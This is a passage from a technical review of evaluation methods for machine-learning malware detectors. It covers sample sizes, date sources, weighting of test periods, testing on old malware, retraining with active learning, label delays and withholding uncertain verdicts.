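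For future datasets, Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of two detections, the lowest they consider stable. It excludes fewer apps, so the sample is closer to the full range of malware, but more of the labels may be wrong. A lower score at this threshold could mean that the added apps are harder to recognise as malware or that some of them are harmless, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

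### How many apps are enough?

None of the 42 datasets that Chow and colleagues surveyed came with a justification for its size. They propose STAS, a sampling method that starts from the formula pollsters use to choose a sample size. To estimate a proportion p within a margin of error e, a researcher needs about

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

where z depends on the required confidence. For a margin of one percentage point, 95% confidence and p = 0.5, n is 9,604. The method adjusts this figure for the number of apps in existence and for checking many characteristics at once, including file size, release year and ten permissions.

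An earlier method, DADA, calculates one sample size for all apps together. It produced the sample of recent Google Play apps in which only 0.78%, or 206 apps, were malware. STAS calculates a minimum for each class separately, then adds benign apps until they outnumber the malware nine to one. For the same period, 2021 to 2023, STAS produced a sample of 196,450 apps.

Chow and colleagues drew three such datasets, using upload dates and a threshold of two. The scores were low.

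| Detector | Average AUT on STAS data, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|
| HCC | 0.46 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.44 |
| Drebin | 0.43 |
| MalScan | 0.35 |
| RAMDA | 0.27 |

Drebin's F1 of 0.43 is 0.29 below its average on the Transcendent dataset. The new data differ from Transcendent in period, market, threshold and type of date, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the drop. Chow and colleagues warn that a lower F1 doesn't necessarily mean a dataset is more representative.

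The scores differed by at most 0.03 between the three datasets, so the sample is large enough to give repeatable results for these years, but another period might give different ones. With one-year windows, three years of data allow only two splits. The size formula also doesn't guarantee enough samples from each malware family, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that rare families may be underrepresented.

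### Should every month count equally?

AUT gives every month the same weight, even December 2016 in Transcendent's dataset, which has only 75 apps. Kan and colleagues explain that AndroZoo collected fewer apps in the last quarter of that year. If about 10% of the 75 apps are malware, missing one more malware sample lowers that month's recall by about 13 percentage points.

*EXE-Bench* objects to AUT for this reason. Its example has two test periods, one with two samples and an F1 of 0, the other with 100 samples and an F1 of 0.8. AUT is 0.4, even though nearly all the samples come from the period with the high score. *EXE-Bench* instead weights each period's F1 by its number of samples:

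T = Σ (n_i / n) × F1_i

Here n_i is the number of samples in period i and n is the total. In the example, T is 0.78.

The objection is strongest for short tests, since one bad month matters much less over 48 months. Even if HCC's F1 had been zero in December 2016, leaving out that month would raise a 48-month average of 0.46 only to 0.47. Chow and colleagues report a rise to 0.49, which seems too large for one month to explain unless their calculation gave that month extra weight.

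Weighting by sample size can also mislead, because the number of samples depends on how researchers collected them. *EXE-Bench*'s own test uses 43,504 Windows programs from January 2019 to April 2022, and 18,864 of them are from the last four months. Those months determine 43% of the score, while the last four months of 2019 determine 2%. A detector that did badly throughout 2019 could still score well.

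Weighting months equally is better for estimating performance in a typical month, as long as each month has enough samples. A researcher can merge very small months with their neighbours before seeing any results.

### Where no upload date exists

Chow and colleagues say that researchers must use publication dates, such as Google Play's upload dates, to model the apps in a market. This is sound advice for Google Play, but following it excludes most of the malware in AndroZoo, which came from other sources. An app sold in several markets also has several publication dates.

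Windows programs have no central market, so researchers must choose between build dates and VirusTotal dates. Raff and Kapoor compared the two for 2.9 million files. In their test set, sorting by build date put only 53% of pairs of files in the same order as sorting by VirusTotal date, barely better than chance. VirusTotal's dates aren't true release dates either, because they show only that a file existed by then. Raff and Kapoor cite earlier work in which another antivirus company saw files up to 100 days sooner.

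VirusTotal can hardly be used to date the programs in some collections. *EXE-Bench* found only 33% of its later test programs there, and people had submitted 45% of those after the dataset's creator collected them. It therefore used build dates and discarded the implausible ones.

Discarding files with bad dates can bias the sample. Raff and Kapoor counted a build date as obviously bad if it was zero, before 1995, in 2030 or later, more than a day after VirusTotal first received the file, or shared by at least 1,000 files. In their training data, 45% of the malware and 24% of the benign files had such dates. Removing these files would lower the share of malware and might remove some families almost entirely. Bad dates aren't always meant to deceive, since some developers set a fixed build date so that compiling the same code twice gives identical files.

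Without upload dates, a researcher can at least run the test twice, once with build dates for all files and once with VirusTotal dates. If the detectors rank in the same order both times, the choice of date probably didn't determine the ranking. A large change in their scores would suggest that the dates need checking before anyone relies on either result.

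## Is a test on future samples alone too strict?

Drebin scored an AUT of 0.50 over four years without being updated, on apps that were all newer than its training data. Both conditions are open to objection. Anyone who runs a detector can retrain it as new samples arrive, and MaMaDroid's developers argue that researchers should also test detectors on old malware.

### The case for testing on old malware

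*MaMaDroid* (Onwuzurike, Mariconti and colleagues, 2017), later revised to answer the TESSERACT rules, argues that a robust detector should recognise past, present and future malware. Its reasons are that every detector misses some malware, that malware authors may build on the missed samples, and that apps once passed as benign on Google Play sometimes turn out to be malicious.

MaMaDroid was tested in all three directions. Its F1 was up to 0.99 on apps from the same period as the training data, 0.86 on apps one year newer, 0.75 after two years and 0.51 after four. Malware made up between 49.7% and 84.85% of the test apps. Flagging every app would give an F1 of 0.66 at the lower share and 0.92 at the higher one, so MaMaDroid's scores in these tests aren't comparable with its F1 of 0.32 in a test with 10% malware.

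Enrico Mariconti, one of MaMaDroid's developers, gave two more reasons in *TESSERACT's evaluation framework and its use of MaMaDroid* (2019), a post on the Bentham's Gaze blog. A test on old samples shows whether a detector can work alone and make up for the failures of other security tools. Malware authors can also get an old sample past a signature scanner by changing small parts that don't affect its behaviour. Mariconti fully accepted the rule that malware and benign apps should come from the same period. MaMaDroid's developers had used separate sources because they didn't know about AndroZoo when they collected their samples.

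The TESSERACT researchers replied that simpler tools, such as signature scanners, would catch the older samples, and that a sample altered to evade them counts as new. Kan and colleagues add that high scores on past malware can be misleading, because a model that has already been trained on those families is expected to score well.

The difficulty of a test on old malware depends on which samples it contains. Antivirus engines recognised most of the malware in a 2014 collection long ago, and the training data for a 2016 detector probably includes related samples. Onwuzurike and colleagues are worried about the malicious apps that nobody had recognised by 2016. A researcher could select these by taking apps that no engine had flagged when training ended but that several engines flagged later. That would probably be a much harder test than one on old malware in general.

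Kan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies may also want to check that a new model still catches older threats, which would require a second test period that predates the training data. They leave open how to design such a test. Reporting its score separately would at least keep easy old samples from raising the main result.

### What monthly updates do to the score

Retraining is a stronger objection, but it applies to training once and then testing for four years, not to date order. Even with retraining, every month's test can contain only apps newer than anything the model has trained on. Kan and colleagues themselves describe the score without updates as a measure of a detector's inherent robustness, which is particularly useful where frequent retraining isn't feasible.

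Kan and colleagues repeated the four-year test with monthly updates. In the version that needed the most labels, all the apps from the past month joined the training data with their correct labels. The versions that needed fewer labels used active learning, in which the detector's owner obtains labels only for the samples likely to improve the model most. They chose the apps the model was least certain about. For Drebin, these are the apps whose sum of weights is closest to the threshold.

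| New apps labelled each month | Labels over four years | Drebin AUT | DeepDrebin AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the new apps, or about 42 a month, gave nearly half the improvement of labelling them all, and labelling 25% gave about 90%.

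With full retraining, Drebin came within 6 points of its cross-validation score of 0.85, and DeepDrebin within 2 points of its 0.84. For an owner who could label everything at once, cross-validation would have been a much better guide than the four-year test without updates. The close match may be partly luck, because the cross-validation models had more training data than the early monthly models, and both could use only features chosen from 2014 apps.

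Updates also changed which detector scored higher. Over four years, Drebin and DeepDrebin were about level without updates, but DeepDrebin led by 1.5 to 5 points with updates. Over the first two years, DeepDrebin led 0.64 to 0.61 without updates, but Drebin led by 3 to 7 points with active learning. Someone who plans to retrain therefore can't choose a detector based on how the models score without updates.

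### How many labels are affordable?

Full retraining required a label for every app in the test period, about 138 a day. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate by Miller and colleagues that an average company can label only 80 samples a day by hand. Labelling 25% of the apps, about 34 a day, would be well within that limit.

But the test used only a sample of the apps that appeared in those years. *DRMD* compares the same 80 reviews with the number of new apps on Google Play, which Onwuzurike and colleagues put at up to 10,000 a day. At that upper bound, a company that had to cover the whole store could review 0.8% of new apps, slightly below the 1% row in the table.

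Several recent studies fix the number of labels instead of the percentage. *CITADEL* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.902 on APIGraph with 50 labels a month and 0.935 with 400, so eight times as many labels added about 3 points. *HYDRA* (2026) reports 0.958 with a budget of 400 labels on AndroZoo apps from 2022 to 2025. *SEED* (2026), which tests budgets of 50 to 250 a month, finds that the existing detector HCL generally did worse on Windows programs and AndroZoo apps when only part of its data had labels.

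A lead of a few points in a single run is weak evidence that one update method is better than another. *R+R* (2024) re-ran a published active-learning detector with the same settings but five different random seeds, the numbers that control the random choices made during training. The best and worst runs differed by 10.6% in average monthly F1.

Labels can also affect the comparison. The methods in *HYDRA* scored between 90% and 95% on the 2022–2025 apps, but between 50% and 96% in its main study, which used a stricter threshold of 15 detections. *HYDRA* attributes the narrower range to wrong labels that hide the differences between methods. The newer apps may also be easier for all the methods.

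The owner's choice of samples matters most when labels are scarce. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* compared eight selection methods on Android apps and seven on Windows programs. The table gives average F1 scores for a random forest, with false alarms fixed at 1% of benign samples.

| Labels for each update | Android F1 | Windows F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 | 0.663 |
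| 1%, chosen at random | 0.780 | 0.767 |
| 1%, least certain | 0.784 | 0.683 |
| 1%, BADGE | 0.801 | 0.783 |
| 10%, BADGE | 0.844 | 0.903 |
| All | 0.861 | 0.914 |

BADGE picks samples that should change the model a lot and that differ from one another. On Windows programs, choosing the least certain 1% did much worse than choosing at random, so Kan and colleagues' large gain from 1% of labels may not carry over to other data. CoreSet chooses samples as different as possible from those already selected. With 1% of labels, it left the detector slightly worse than no update on both platforms.

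According to the paper, the Android training apps date from 2017 to 2021 and the test apps from January 2020 to June 2022. Unless this is a misprint, the first model trained on some apps that were newer than some of its test apps, so its score without updates is probably too high.

### Retraining on labels that have not arrived

Kan and colleagues retrained on labels that a detector's owner wouldn't have had at the time. The apps' VirusTotal results had settled by the time of the study, but a model updated in February 2015 would have needed correct labels for apps from January. Kan and colleagues call full monthly retraining an upper bound on performance and probably impractical because of its cost, and the early labels are another reason to treat it that way.

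Active learning depends less on VirusTotal because analysts can inspect a few dozen apps themselves. But its published scores are calculated as if the analysts finish before the next update and make no mistakes.

Automated analysis can be late too. According to *ADAPT* (2025), sandboxes can't keep up with the number of files that arrive each day, so long queues form. Newer datasets don't necessarily solve the problem. The labels in *EMBER2024* (2025) come from the most recent VirusTotal results, collected at least 90 days after the first query. They are suitable for scoring but come too late to simulate monthly retraining realistically.

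Botacin and Gomes (2024), in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, measured the harm such delays cause. They sorted the Drebin collection by date of first submission to VirusTotal and divided it into 250 rounds of 500 samples. A monitoring program compared the model's predictions with the true labels and triggered retraining when it detected drift. Botacin and Gomes then delayed the labels by different numbers of rounds.

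They measured exposure, which counts a missed malware sample again in every round until the detector catches it:

exposure = Σ (malware samples still undetected in round d), over all rounds d

A sample that goes undetected for three rounds adds three to the total exposure. With immediate labels, retraining cut exposure by about half. When labels came 81 rounds late, exposure was 50% higher than with immediate labels, and with longer delays retraining no longer helped. With a second monitoring program, retraining stopped helping when labels came more than 61 rounds late.

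These delays don't correspond to a set number of months, because each round has a fixed number of samples, not a fixed length of time. A 50% rise in exposure doesn't mean a 50% fall in recall, because the same missed sample counts many times. The experiment is good evidence that late labels can cancel the benefit of retraining, but it doesn't establish how long a delay would do so for a detector in use today.

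A model's own predictions, known as pseudo-labels, can temporarily replace true labels that arrive late. Botacin and Gomes had a second classifier supply pseudo-labels until the true labels arrived. This removed much of the harm from a delay of 21 rounds but less from a delay of 71.

Pseudo-labels can make a detector worse when there are no true labels to correct them. When *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* retrained the Windows detector only on its own most confident verdicts, F1 was 0.609 or lower, compared with 0.663 without retraining. Wrong verdicts entered the training data and led to more wrong verdicts.

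### Withholding uncertain verdicts

An owner with too few labels can also have the detector withhold its least certain verdicts, as in the tests where Drebin left 15% of apps undecided. Kan and colleagues found that detectors left fewer apps undecided when the training data contained a higher share of malware. For Drebin, the number fell from 29,391 to 10,891, and AUT over four years rose from 0.54 to 0.56. For DeepDrebin, the number fell from 35,127 to 19,695, and AUT rose from 0.61 to 0.64.

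Over the first two years, this version of DeepDrebin scored 0.80, while DeepDrebin with the same training share and labels for 25% of new apps scored 0.79. The comparison favours withholding decisions, because the score excludes the undecided apps.

Withholding verdicts can also lower F1. Herzog and colleagues explain that F1 rises when the detector withholds a wrong verdict, falls when it withholds a correct malware verdict, and doesn't change when it withholds a correct benign one. Suppose a detector catches 40 of 100 malware samples and raises 10 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.53. If it withholds 20 of the correct detections and 5 of the false alarms, F1 drops to 0.38. Something similar may explain why MaMaDroid's score fell when it could leave apps undecided.

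Herzog and colleagues therefore also measure how many of a detector's mistakes are in the samples it sends to analysts under a fixed monthly quota. This is closer to what the detector's owner needs to know, because analysts prevent few errors if they mostly review samples the detector already classified correctly.

### Matching the test to the question

A test on future samples alone is too strict only if someone treats its result as the accuracy of a detector that receives updates. Other uses of a detector require different tests.

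| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| How accurate is the detector if programs don't change? | Cross-validation within the latest year, with matching dates and a realistic share of malware |
| How long does it last without updates? | Train once, then test every month on later apps |
| How accurate is it with regular updates? | Test every month on later apps, and update only with labels available by then |
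| Does it still catch old malware? | Test separately on older samples, including malware that engines recognised late |

The third test has to imitate a particular owner. For a company that can check 2,400 apps a month and waits a month for the results, one round could go like this:

1. The current model classifies every app from March. The researcher scores these verdicts with the most recent labels.
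2. The researcher selects 2,400 of the March apps for checking, using only the model's output and the apps' features.
3. At the end of March, the researcher retrains the model with the apps selected in February, whose labels have now arrived.
4. The new model classifies the apps from April.

The researcher should publish the quota, the delay and the source of the labels with the score, because changing any of them could change the result.

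Updates don't have to be monthly. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared models that they never retrained, retrained at fixed intervals or retrained only after detecting drift. Retraining after drift was about as accurate as retraining at fixed intervals and required far fewer new models. Their method detects drift from the features of new samples, so it can work before those samples are labeled, but retraining still requires the labels.
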